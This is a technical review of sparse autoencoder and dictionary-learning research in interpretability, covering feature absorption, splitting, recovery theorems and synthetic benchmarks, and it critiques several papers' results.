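Tang and colleagues also varied how often features occur, and concluded that recovery is best near their sparse regime. They describe the values they tested, from 0.005 to 0.1, as the probability that a feature is absent. These seem to be the probabilities that it is present, because the results for 0.01 repeat those of the main experiment, where a feature is present 1% of the time. If so, the TopK network did best on the densest data, recovering 98.8% of the features when 100 were active per point. Anchoring helped most on the sparsest data, with five active per point, where it raised JumpReLU's recovery from 11.8% to 74.8%.

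One set of results can't be right as printed. In a test that varies the number of features, anchoring reportedly raises a ReLU network's recovery at 1,000 features from 0% to 85.5%, although the main experiment reports 0% for the same method. The mean best cosine in that test is 0.292, but it would be at least 0.81 if 85.5% of the features had a match above 0.95.

In a test on real data, Tang and colleagues embedded the ImageNet photographs with the image model CLIP and used the mean embedding of each of the 1,000 classes as a stand-in for a true feature. When they anchored 30 units to such means, recovery of class means rose from 0% to about 24% for all three TopK variants. This is the most striking gain in the paper but also the hardest to interpret. Class means are likely to share a large component, the average of all the images, so a unit anchored to one class could match similar classes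 even if the rest of the network had learned nothing new. Each class mean also mixes all the features that tend to appear in that class's photographs.

Anchoring therefore requires knowing some of the features in advance. For a transcoder, this means knowing both the input direction and the matching output direction of each. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such anchors may not exist and that their quality matters.

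In a plain ReLU network without a penalty on its activity, the data don't determine the features even with anchoring, although their abstract says that anchoring restores identifiability. A spare unit with encoder vector a_1 and decoder vector −a_1 exactly cancels a unit anchored to a_1. After all 100 anchored units are cancelled this way, another 2d units can copy the input in any basis. On the bench, this takes 1,736 of the 16,000 units and gives zero reconstruction error and zero anchoring penalty without recovering any of the other 900 features.

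## What optimal dictionaries contain when features occur together

The Linear Representation Bench switches each feature on independently, and the recovery theorems make similar assumptions. Concepts in text are often far more dependent. For example, a text about a labrador is always about a dog. When one feature appears only together with another, a dictionary of the true features may not be optimal, so even an ideal optimiser with unlimited samples may not recover them.

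### A feature that never appears alone

Let the perpendicular vectors a_1 and a_2 be the parent feature ("dog") and the child feature ("labrador"). The child occurs only with the parent, and both have strength 1, so each data point from this family is either a_1 or a_1 + a_2. The loss is ½‖y − ŷ‖² plus λ times the sum of the units' outputs, and decoder vectors have length 1. Each of two pairs of decoder vectors reconstructs these data points perfectly, with the following sums of outputs.

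| Data point | Units along a_1 and a_2 | Units along a_1 and (a_1 + a_2)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| a_1 | 1 | 1 |
| a_1 + a_2 | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The merged direction lowers the loss by about 0.59λ on every data point that contains the child, however rare the child is. The "dog" unit is then inactive on labradors. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In their best-known example, a unit for "starts with S" does not respond to some words that start with S, because units for those words have absorbed its direction. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives the same explanation, that a sparse network benefits from merging features that occur together.

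No other dictionary does better than the merged one. Decoder vectors have length 1, so the output ŷ can't be longer than the sum of the units' outputs. The loss on y is therefore at least ½‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖ŷ‖, whose minimum is λ‖y‖ − λ²/2 when λ < ‖y‖. A dictionary reaches this bound if it has a unit pointing along y, and the merged dictionary has one for each of the two data points. Plascencia cites a proof of the same two-feature optimum from a research agenda on superposition.

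A one-layer encoder can compute the merged code if the weights are untied. With zero bias, the encoder vectors a_1 − a_2 and √2 a_2 output (1, 0) on a_1 and (0, √2) on a_1 + a_2. So a weak encoder doesn't cause the absorption here.

The calculation depends on two things, the strengths and the strictness of the nesting. Suppose first that the strengths x_1 and x_2 vary, and that the child's unit points at an angle θ from a_1. Exact reconstruction then costs λ times

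x_1 + x_2 tan(θ/2),

so a smaller angle is always cheaper. But the parent's unit must output x_1 − x_2/tan θ, which can't be negative, so tan θ must be at least as large as the largest ratio x_2/x_1 in the data. If both strengths lie between 1 and 2, that ratio is 2 and the best θ is 63°. The child's unit then has a cosine of 0.89 with a_2, which misses the usual cut-off of 0.95. If the child can be arbitrarily strong while the parent is weak, θ goes to 90° and the true pair is optimal.

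Suppose the strengths are 1 again, but the child sometimes appears alone. If the child's unit leans towards the parent, it reconstructs the child-only data points imperfectly, so the best direction balances this error against the saving in the penalty. For λ = 0.01, with the parent's unit fixed on a_1, the best direction for the child's unit is as follows.

| Share of the child's appearances without the parent | Angle from a_2 | Cosine with a_2 |
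|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5° | 0.997 |
| 5% | 10° | 0.99 |
| 2.5% | 18° | 0.95 |
| 1% | 45° | 0.71 |

The transition scales with the penalty λ. Full merging happens only if the child appears alone less than about 1.2λ times as often as it appears with its parent, so when λ is small, the child must almost never appear without its parent.

### Counting active units instead of their outputs

Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active units doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to merge features. A merged unit can represent two features when they occur together, which under TopK frees a place for another feature. *C²R* (2026) has a lemma showing that, at equal reconstruction quality, both L1 and TopK strictly favour splitting or absorption over the ideal decomposition. The freed place is useful only if K is smaller than the number of features in the data point, a condition that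 matters for the positive results below.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a penalty λ on each active unit makes it worthwhile to drop the children altogether. Each child has the direction v + αr_i, where v is a shared parent direction and the r_i are at right angles to v and to each other. With k children active at strength 1, a dictionary of children costs λk and leaves no error. A dictionary containing only v costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

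λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

For α = 1, the threshold is 2 with two active children and 1.11 with ten. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but it is a different failure from the labrador example, where the parent's unit lost some data points to the child's unit. Here the children have no units.

The comparison covers only these two dictionaries. If the network has enough units, a dictionary with one unit for each combination of children has a lower loss than both at every λ, because it has no reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty of λ. When two of three children are active at a time, three units are enough.

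The formula predicted the crossover to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings, but the test computed the same two losses on random samples, so the agreement mostly confirms the algebra. In a stronger test with trained TopK networks, the prediction was within one step of K in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues also studied SAEs for the language model Pythia-160M, using a measure that compares how closely decoder vectors match parent and child directions. On word families they had not used to design the measure, the results followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. They had developed this measure, with a different version for each layer, after finding that their preregistered one depended mainly on family size.

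### Absorbing patterns an encoder can produce

Tang and colleagues also have a theorem on nested concepts, Theorem 3.8 of *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In its setup, a parent concept is present exactly when at least one of its sub-concepts is. The theorem starts from an encoder with one unit per parent, each active on all of its parent's sub-concepts and nothing else. For every parent, some sub-concept can then get its own unit while the parent's unit responds only to the other sub-concepts. In their example, one unit responds to border collies and another to the three remaining dog breeds.

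The theorem shows that some encoder produces this pattern. It doesn't compare the loss of the two patterns, so it can't show that training favors absorption. Tang and colleagues connect the pattern to the loss through their theorem on spurious minima, but that theorem's proof has a gap, and the theorem covers only the loss on single features. If the parent is a feature with its own direction, it always occurs with a child, so the whole family has weight zero in that loss. Tang and colleagues list the assumption of independent features as a limitation.

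The premise also needs a threshold or TopK when there are many features. Counting the ways a plane through the origin can divide random points shows that, in the reference case, every direction has a positive inner product with at least about 2,800 of the 16,384 features. A ReLU unit without a bias therefore can't respond to one breed alone.

### What every optimum must satisfy

A calculation on two features doesn't show what happens in a large dictionary trained on real activations, whose true structure nobody knows. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) avoids this problem by assuming nothing about how the data arose. He asks which relations between units must hold at any local minimum of the L1 objective, using an argument from Gribonval and Schnass's *Dictionary Identification*. The optimiser chooses non-negative codes freely for each data point, without an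 encoder. A fixed vector b, added to every reconstruction, centres the data.

The argument is based on whether slightly changing one unit's outputs lowers the loss. Suppose that unit 1 outputs a little less whenever unit 2 is active. The decoder can compensate by tilting unit 2's vector towards unit 1's. This adds no L1 penalty as long as unit 1's output was positive on all those data points. If its output was already zero on some of them, it would become negative there, and correcting that would increase the L1 penalty. The optimum therefore depends on unit 2's outputs when unit 1 is off.

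For two units whose vectors form an angle θ, Dorrell's condition amounts to

min z_2 ≤ (1 − cos θ) · E[z_2] ≤ max z_2,

where the minimum and maximum run over the data points on which unit 1 is off, and E[z_2] is unit 2's average output over all the data. The same must hold with the units exchanged. For more units, Dorrell replaces the interval with a convex hull.

Nested features fail this test. A "labrador" unit is always off when the "dog" unit is off, so the minimum and maximum are both zero. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means that the two units have the same direction. Rare independent features pass at any angle, because each takes its full range of values while the other is off. Mutually exclusive features at right angles pass as well, and Dorrell uses this to explain two familiar observations about SAEs:

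- Feature splitting: a narrow SAE has one unit for "mathematics", and a wider one has units for "geometry" and "topology" but none for mathematics as a whole. The children are mutually exclusive, so they are stable.
- Feature absorption: the parent's unit survives but responds only where no child has its own unit. The parent has become one more exclusive category, "a dog of some other breed".

When features are rare, a unit can satisfy the pairwise condition without having the right direction. In the reference case, a unit's average output is about 1/5,500 of its output when active, so a single data point with the child but not the parent is enough to satisfy the condition, even if thousands of others contain both. The table for λ = 0.01 shows that a unit's direction can lean far towards the parent in that situation.

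Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 small. He found no violations on the training distribution among 3,700 sufficiently active units, or 14 million ordered pairs. The same SAE violated the condition when he applied it to other layers, to French and German Wikipedia, or to computer code, which shows that the condition does not hold automatically. On French Wikipedia, for example, a unit for French loan words was active every time a unit for "as" or "like" was. Since language is full of strictly nested concepts, their absence from the trained dictionary supports the theory, though only for pairs and for samples of up to 100 units at a time.

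### Missing features and opposite directions

A similar condition restricts what an optimal dictionary can leave out. The reconstruction may omit a concept if the concept varies enough while each unit is off. It can't omit "labrador" while leaving the "dog" unit unchanged, even if the two directions are orthogonal. With one unit for the family, a small penalty and no centring, the best direction is the leading eigenvector of the average of y yᵀ. If one dog in ten is a labrador, that vector is tilted 6° from a_1 towards a_2. A larger penalty loosens the constraint, so the dictionary can leave out more.

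Some dictionaries also contain pairs of units that have opposite decoder vectors and are active on a large share of the data. Dorrell cites an earlier study that found such pairs in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2, with each unit active on 10% to 50% of data points. He solves the case of one-dimensional data exactly. With a small penalty, the loss from coding a number t with offset b is proportional to |t − b|, and the best b is the median. If t equals its lowest value more than half of the time, that value is the median, and a single unit codes everything above it. Otherwise, data lies on both sides of the median, and a non-negative code needs one unit for each side. The two units have opposite directions, and neither is active more than half of the time, which matches the observations. In this case a pair of units represents one quantity, so counting units would overstate the number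 of features.

### Splitting in very wide dictionaries

The lower bound from the labrador example applies to every data point, so with unlimited width the best dictionary has a unit along each ray from b on which data lie, except that points closer to b than λ need no unit. Dorrell derives the unlimited-width result from earlier work on convex matrix factorisation. He also shows that with about N²/2 units for N data points, the problem can be written in a convex form, which guarantees that every local minimum is global.

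Features need not be nested for an optimal dictionary to contain units for their combinations. In the reference case, three independent features of strength 1 are active, with a total penalty of about 3λ, whereas a unit dedicated to that combination would have a penalty of √3 λ, or 1.7λ. The wide limit would therefore have a unit for each of the 730 billion possible combinations. By Dorrell's test, another unit could help if any data point has a residual longer than λ. With the true features, each active unit falls short by λ, so the residual has a length of about √3 λ and more units would help.

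An SAE with a few spare units can still recover the features, because any particular pair of independent features occurs together so rarely that a unit dedicated to it lowers the L1 objective very little. But under this objective, splitting doesn't stop at any width short of one unit per ray, and the number of rays is infinite if feature strengths vary continuously.

Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that they apply to ideal codes, whereas a ReLU encoder restricts the codes a network can produce.

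### Adding units one at a time

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, presented at ICML 2026, finds several of these failures in the population objective, which rules out finite data and poor optimisation as their only cause. Its analysis concerns how much of the residual projects above the sparsity threshold. A short calculation shows why that quantity matters. Suppose that a network with residual r gains a unit with direction u. The best non-negative output is u · r − λ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the loss falls on average by

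½ E[max(u · r − λ, 0)²].

The direction with the largest value is the most useful next unit, but it isn't necessarily a feature. In the labrador example, with λ close to zero and the child present in half of the family's data points, the best first unit lies 32° from a_1, between the parent and the merged direction. The remainder points one way on dogs without the child and the opposite way on labradors, so the best second unit is 0.53 a_1 − 0.85 a_2, which resembles neither feature. Training adjusts all units together and could still correct this, but the example shows how an early choice changes which unit is best next.

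The ICML paper also distinguishes static from sequential effects. Merging and splitting are properties of the fixed objective, while absorption and differences between random seeds arise as earlier selections change the residual. Separately, the paper notes that a one-layer ReLU encoder may be unable to switch a unit on and off at the right data points.

It also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activation pattern (the data points where it is present), and shows that neither implies the other in general. In the absorbed dictionary, the first unit has exactly the parent's direction but misses all the labradors, while the second is active on exactly the labradors but has a cosine of 0.71 with the child's direction. Someone using the dictionary to identify which concepts are present would want correct activation patterns, whereas the recovery theorems in earlier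 sections concern directions. The two kinds of recovery coincide under special conditions, for instance when single-feature events dominate.

### When the features are the only efficient dictionary

The negative results do not rule out a different objective. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, fix the number of active features instead of penalising their strengths, and prove that the true features are then hard to replace. The proofs have machine-checked versions in Lean.

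Here, a dictionary of size m and description length k consists of m unit vectors and a code that describes every data point using at most k of them, with non-negative strengths. The vectors must also satisfy a lower restricted isometry property, which requires that, for some fixed γ > 0, any combination of at most 2k of them with weights v has length at least γ‖v‖. This makes each code unique. The reference case meets the condition with γ = 0.22, since the Gram matrix of any six of its features has a smallest eigenvalue of at least 1 − 5 × 0.19 = 0.05, and √0.05 ≈ 0.22.

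The theory postulates that such a dictionary exists with n features and description length s, and calls its features atoms. A rival dictionary is efficient if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has the same size and the same description length, m = n and k = s;
- it has a shorter description length, k < s;
- it is smaller and has less than twice the description length, m < n and k < 2s.

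Theorem 1 states that any efficient dictionary that describes every data point exactly is the atomic dictionary, up to the order of its vectors. A smaller exact dictionary must therefore use at least 2s vectors on some data point. The proof links each atom to the vectors in the competing dictionary that reconstruct it, then uses Hall's marriage theorem to match every atom with a different vector. This matching is impossible if the competing dictionary has fewer vectors than there are atoms. Earlier uniqueness theorems compared dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, so this result covers many more alternatives.

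This result requires a strong assumption about the data, which Peng and colleagues call richness. Every set of s features must occur together, and the strengths within each set must not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. In the reference case, this requires infinitely many data points with varying strengths for each of the 730 billion sets. If all strengths were 1, a dictionary with one vector per set would have description length 1, as in Dorrell's wide limit. With varying strengths, no finite dictionary can achieve this, because the data fill s-dimensional regions and codes that use fewer than s vectors cover only lower-dimensional ones. Nested features also violate richness, since a child never occurs without its parent.

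### Recovery by dictionaries that are too small

A real SAE is probably smaller than the number of features and reconstructs the data imperfectly. Theorem 2, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let p_i be the share of data points that contain feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. For any target accuracy there is a constant C, independent of m and n, such that a near-optimal dictionary of size m recovers every feature with

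p_i ≥ C · T(m).

Recovery here includes both a feature's direction and its activation pattern. Each data point must contain exactly s features. Among the data points that contain any given feature, every other feature must be absent from at least a fixed fraction. The feature strengths must have a density bounded above and below on the interval from 0 to 1.

The first step of the proof is to show that the learned dictionary reproduces the subspace spanned by each common set of atoms. This is difficult because nearby data points could use different learned vectors. The isometry property prevents the choice of vectors from changing too abruptly, so all points in some region of the subspace use the same set of learned vectors. Intersecting the recovered subspaces then isolates the individual atoms.

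The guarantee depends heavily on how unequal the frequencies are. If all features are equally common, as in the reference case, and the unknown constant is at least 1, at most one feature can be missing. Ignoring that constant, the guarantee covers about √m features if p_i is proportional to 1/i², and about m^(1/3) if p_i is proportional to 1/i^1.5. For m = 16,384, those are 128 and 25 features. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share, and they regard the bound as loose.

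In the theorem, a dictionary is near-optimal if its mean squared reconstruction error is at most C_0 times the lowest error that any dictionary of size m and description length s can reach, where C_0 is a fixed constant above 1. The code can be any function of the data point, and s must equal the true number of active features. Peng and colleagues describe near-optimal dictionaries as the kind an SAE can learn in practice, but they don't prove that gradient descent reaches them.

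The theorem doesn't account for the limits of a one-layer encoder. When m = n, the lowest possible error is zero, so an error within a factor C_0 of it must also be zero. Theorem 1 implies that zero error requires the exact codes, which a one-layer encoder can't produce, by the rank argument of O'Neill and colleagues. For smaller m, the encoder's added error may be harmless. In the reference case, the 0.2% error of the true features with K = 3 matters only if the features missing from the dictionary account for a similarly small part of the data.

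### Parents and children in the atomic theory

Theorem 3 extends the principle to nested data, in which every family has one parent and two children, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A near-optimal dictionary then recovers the activation patterns of all three features for every sufficiently common family. It doesn't necessarily recover their directions, because for any t ≥ 0

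x_1 a_1 + x_2 a_2 = (x_1 + t x_2) a_1 + x_2 (a_2 − t a_1).

Both sides use two vectors with non-negative strengths and activate them on the same data points. The child's vector can tilt away from the parent without changing the error.

Absorption would require the child's learned direction to lean towards the parent, which corresponds to a negative t. The parent's strength would then become negative on data points where the child is much stronger. Peng and colleagues assume that such points exist, and the earlier calculation with varying strengths gave the same condition for L1. When strengths are fixed at 1 and each data point can use two units, the true pair and the absorbed pair both reconstruct the data perfectly, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them.

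The theory also explains splitting by the number of units available to a family of features. Peng and colleagues use the example of pets, cats and dogs. With one unit, the best direction is a mixture that is active on all pets. With two units, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no unit is active on every pet. With three units, the parent feature, "pet", returns. They call the mixtures molecules and predict that the parent will disappear at intermediate widths and come back at large ones, which they call mesoscale splitting. A limit on active units below s would favour molecules at every width, because a molecule uses one active unit where separate parent and child units would use two.

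### Tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three consequences of the theory on two text embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 dimensions) and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (4,096 dimensions). They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on embeddings of 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that common features persist as SAEs grow. In SAEs with 4,096 units, 73% of decoder vectors for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts share features. Between 26% and 59% of vectors matched across pairs of training sets, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

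Two vectors counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46°. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions would almost never be that close, so the matches aren't accidental, but the threshold is much looser than the 0.95 used in synthetic tests. Agreement between SAEs also shows only that the vectors are stable, since every SAE may learn "pet plus dog" if that is the best direction at several widths. The tests can therefore refute the theory more easily than they can confirm that the shared vectors are atoms.

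The third prediction concerns hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species, where labels show when each concept is present. Recovery generally improved with width and was best at the two largest widths. For Gemini, the unit for texts that begin with "a" behaved as the theory predicts. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of texts on which that unit was active.

| Units | K | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
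|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 units, separate units covered "ab", "ap" and "as" in place of the unit for their parent, "a", and each was mixed with the parent's direction. With 131,072 units, the parent's unit covered all three again.

However, K grew with width in these runs, and only the two largest SAEs had K = 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same sparsity as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from limiting active units too tightly. This fits the calculations for TopK, in which merging helps only when too few units can be active, but it weakens the evidence that the parent returns because the dictionary is larger. If so, the choice of K matters at least as much as width, and nobody knows the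 true number of active features in a real model.

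## Training runs that reconstruct well without recovering the features

With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the features and can check whether a trained network has recovered them. In many such runs, the network reconstructs the data well but its weights don't match the features. Each of these runs violates at least one assumption of the recovery theorems, so none contradicts them.

### One-bit compression

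*Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* proves this failure in one case, where the features are the d coordinate axes. Each coordinate is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values are Gaussian with variance 1/p. The network has fewer units than dimensions (M < d), and each unit outputs only the sign of its input. Each training step computes the best linear decoder for the current encoder, updates the encoder by gradient descent and rescales its weight vectors to length 1.

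By the main theorem, as d grows with M/d fixed, the encoder follows the same path as on Gaussian data with no sparsity. Its singular vectors stay close to their random starting values while its singular values approach 1. Training therefore ends at M orthogonal directions unrelated to the features, and the error per coordinate is 1 − (2/π)(M/d). The proof treats a sparse data point as a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random mask of zeros and ones. A unit with random weights mixes all the coordinates, so every mask affects it in nearly the same way, and the proof can replace the mask with its average.

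The loss is lower for random directions than for the true features when the data are sparse. A network whose units each read one coordinate has an error of 1 − (M/d)(E|x_1|)², which for sparse Gaussian data is 1 − (2p/π)(M/d). With M = d/2 and p = 0.1, the random directions have an error of 0.68 and the true features 0.97. The features do badly because a sign unit always outputs +1 or −1, so the decoder adds a wrong value when the unit's feature is absent. If the nonzero values were ±1/√p instead of Gaussian, the features would have the lower error only for p above 2/π, or 0.64, when the data are hardly sparse.

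An SAE also has a linear decoder, but its units can be inactive and it has more units than dimensions, so the theorem has little bearing on SAEs. It does show that sparsity in the data doesn't help if the network has no way to represent an absent feature.

### A grid of nested features

Plascencia's networks are much closer to the SAEs used on language models, with ReLU units, untied weights, trained encoder biases and an L1 penalty λ. The data contain 256 random features in 64 dimensions. Each feature is present in one data point in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2, except that some features are children that occur only with a parent. Plascencia ran ten of the 165 planned combinations of nesting, penalty and width, with 20 random starts each. Each run lasted 200,000 updates on the full data set of 262,144 points.

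The table below shows seven of the ten settings. The last column compares the fraction of units active per data point with the fraction of features present.

| Nested pairs | λ | Units | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 (of 256) | Density of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 15× too high |
| half | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 13× |
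| half | 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 13× |
| half | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 19× |
| half | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 20× |
| all | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 28× |
| half | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34.3 | 10× |

No run recovered the dictionary, although the reconstruction error was at most about 0.1% of the squared length of the data. No unit met the study's definition of a merged feature. With 256 random weight vectors, the median best cosine would be about 0.34, so training moved the units towards the features, but the units were still far from them.

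Short training doesn't explain this. Plascencia continued the best 256-unit setting to 400,000 updates, and the median cosine rose from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches reached the same plateau within 60,000 steps. It also took little enough compute to cover all 165 settings, and none of those 3,300 further runs recovered or merged features. (A third of them had only 128 units and couldn't have recovered 256 features.) The strict cut-off of 0.95 isn't the cause, since at 0.90 the best setting still matched only 34 features. Nesting isn't the cause either, because the networks did just as badly when all features were independent.

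Tuning is a more likely cause. The largest penalty was 0.01, one hundredth of the weakest feature strength. Between 75 and 123 units were active on data points that contained four to eight features. A ReLU network with at least 2d units, here 128, can copy its input without finding any features, and such a weak penalty does little to prevent this. No run in the study used a larger penalty or a TopK limit. On the Linear Representation Bench, TopK networks recovered most features where plain ReLU networks recovered none.

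The data are also much harder than the theorems allow. With eight random features active in 64 dimensions, the cross-talk has a standard deviation of about 0.54, while the strengths start at 1. On a typical data point, a tied network with exactly the right features and a threshold of 1 would wrongly activate about eight units and miss about one present feature in five. The worst-case condition for reading off the support, (2s − 1)μ < a/b, fails by a factor of about 15. The true features would thus probably reconstruct these data much worse than the trained networks do, in which case training to reduce reconstruction error would not favor them.

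The study's finding of no merging is weaker evidence than its finding of no recovery, because its test can miss merges. It counts a merge only if the merged vector's cosine with the child is at most 0.90. For a nested pair with strengths between 1 and 2, the best merged vector has a cosine of 0.89 with the child when the two features are perpendicular. If the parent and child overlap by more than about 0.06, that cosine exceeds 0.90 and the merge isn't counted. Roughly three in ten random pairs overlap that much.

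### Unequal frequencies and too few units

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger data set in *SynthSAEBench*, meant to resemble the activations of a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. The most common feature appears in 40% of data points and the rarest in 0.05%. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child occurs only when its parent does, and siblings never occur together.

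This design breaks several assumptions. The feature frequencies differ by a factor of 800, whereas the theorem of Chen and colleagues allows them to differ only by a power of log n. Many features also never appear alone. The recommended network has only 4,096 units, too few to recover every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has units.

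Five kinds of SAE were each trained on 200 million data points, with 15 to 45 active units on average, and scored on MCC and F1. MCC pairs units with features one to one and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. F1 measures how well a unit's activity predicts whether its best-matching feature is present, with 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, but they reconstructed the data poorly.

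Of the five kinds of SAE, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best, but their learned features scored poorly, so ranking by reconstruction would have put the wrong kind first. These SAEs choose their active units one at a time, subtracting each unit's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the same data features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better but learned worse features.

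The researchers also trained a logistic regression with the true labels for each of the 4,096 most common features. These detectors reached an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison with SAE units favours the detectors somewhat, because each had a threshold tuned to maximise F1, whereas an SAE unit counts as active whenever its output is positive. But a logistic regression, like an SAE unit, computes one weighted sum of the input and applies a threshold. A one-layer encoder with the right weights could therefore detect these features well, and most of the gap must come from the weights and thresholds that training finds.

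### Several inference steps

In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* tested BeFOND, a method with no encoder, on the same kind of data. For each data point, BeFOND estimates the probability that each feature is present and repeatedly updates all the estimates. A feature's estimate falls when overlapping features already account for the evidence for it.

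The paper proves that if the data contain Gaussian noise and a feature overlaps with another without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum w · y exactly equals the probability that the feature is present. The direction in which the evidence changes fastest depends on how likely the other feature is, so it differs between data points, while w is fixed. This extends the rank argument of O'Neill and colleagues from exact strengths to the probability of presence. The logistic regressions show that a weighted sum can still give a good approximation.

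The second change concerns rare features, which plain gradient descent learns slowly. The paper proves that, with the codes held fixed, if the most common feature is k times as frequent as the rarest, the slowest direction takes at least k times as long to learn as the fastest. On this benchmark, k is about 800. BeFOND's learning rule divides out the frequency. The theorem doesn't cover training in which the codes change along with the dictionary.

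With one unit per feature, BeFOND had the best MCC and F1 of any method compared, including the best F1 on the rarest quarter of the features. With 4,096 units, it had the highest MCC at every level of overlap, and its lead over the one-layer SAEs grew as overlap increased. Removing the interactions between features reduced recovery at high overlap. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK network. Matching pursuit also uses several steps per data point but found worse features, so extra inference steps don't help by themselves.

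### The wrong number of active units

Some failures occur even when the features are perpendicular and the network has one unit for each. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between features and an average of 11 active per sample. They trained BatchTopK networks with 5, 11 and 18 active units. The network with 11 learned the features exactly. With 18, many units were still right, but with 5, every unit mixed several features.

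This mixing lowers the loss. When limited to 5 active units, a network with the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained network. On a plot of reconstruction against sparsity, the usual way to compare SAEs, the correct dictionary would look worse than the wrong one.

The paper's theorem treats two perpendicular features, tied weights, no biases and one active unit. Let P_1 be the share of data points that contain only a_1, and P_12 the share that contain both features, all at strength 1. Turn the first unit's vector by an angle θ from a_1 towards a_2. The average squared error is then

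P_1 sin²θ + P_12 (1 − sin 2θ).

At θ = 0, the first term is flat and the second falls with slope −2P_12, so a small tilt always lowers the loss and the true dictionary isn't a local minimum. The best angle satisfies tan 2θ = 2P_12/P_1. It is 32° when points with both features are as common as points with a_1 alone, but only 0.6° when they are a hundredth as common. The effect would be negligible in the reference case, where a given pair of features almost never occurs together. It matters when features are common or strongly correlated, as in the 50-feature test, where the most frequent feature appeared in about a third of the data.

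Taken literally, the theorem also predicts a tilt for independent features. But in a smaller test with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no mixing when the features were uncorrelated, probably because their trained networks have a decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out. This constant vector can supply the average contribution of the features that the limit excludes, so only correlations make the units tilt. In the test, positive correlations tilted the vectors towards each other and negative ones tilted them apart.

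Whether the number of active units falls or rises during training matters too. A network that started with 20 active units and came down to 11 learned the correct features. One that started with 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones, which suggests that the mixed solution is a local minimum even with the right number of active units.

In the synthetic tests, the average absolute cosine between decoder vectors was lowest at the true number of active units, so the researchers used it to estimate the right number for SAEs on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average rose sharply below about 200 active units, and the SAEs were best at detecting labelled concepts near that point. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active units, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too few. The estimate is rough, because in one Gemma layer the average was nearly flat over a wide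 range.

### Agreement between random starts

When the true features are unknown, researchers can at least check whether networks trained from different random starts learn the same dictionary. Liu did this in modular-arithmetic experiments, measuring agreement as the average cosine between each decoder vector and its closest match in another run. When the loss settled, the dictionaries agreed no better than random ones. Agreement kept rising long afterward and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

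Stopping when the loss flattened would therefore have been far too early in this case. But longer training doesn't always help. In Plascencia's runs, the reconstruction error also collapsed within a few thousand updates, but doubling the training time left the match with the true features unchanged.

Agreement measured partway through training can also be misleading. In one of Liu's tests, resampling inactive units raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but agreement then fell below the level reached without resampling.

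### What a cosine leaves out

A decoder vector can match a feature's direction while its unit is active on the wrong data points, as happens with the parent's unit in an absorbed dictionary. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measures how often this happens. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and the network kept 22 of the features. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 units on the compressed data. For each kept feature, Bal found the decoder vector with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it and tested whether that vector's unit was active on data containing only that feature.

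The paper's figures don't support its headline result that up to 77% of the features that pass a cosine of 0.90 have a unit that never responds to them. The 77% comes from an SAE in which 17 of the 22 matched units never responded, but only one of those 17 matches had passed the cut-off. In a rerun, 2 of the 22 passing matches in a good SAE had unresponsive units, as did 3 of 18 in a poor one. In the original experiments, the poor SAE's share of passing features was about 11%, so these rates depend heavily on the run.

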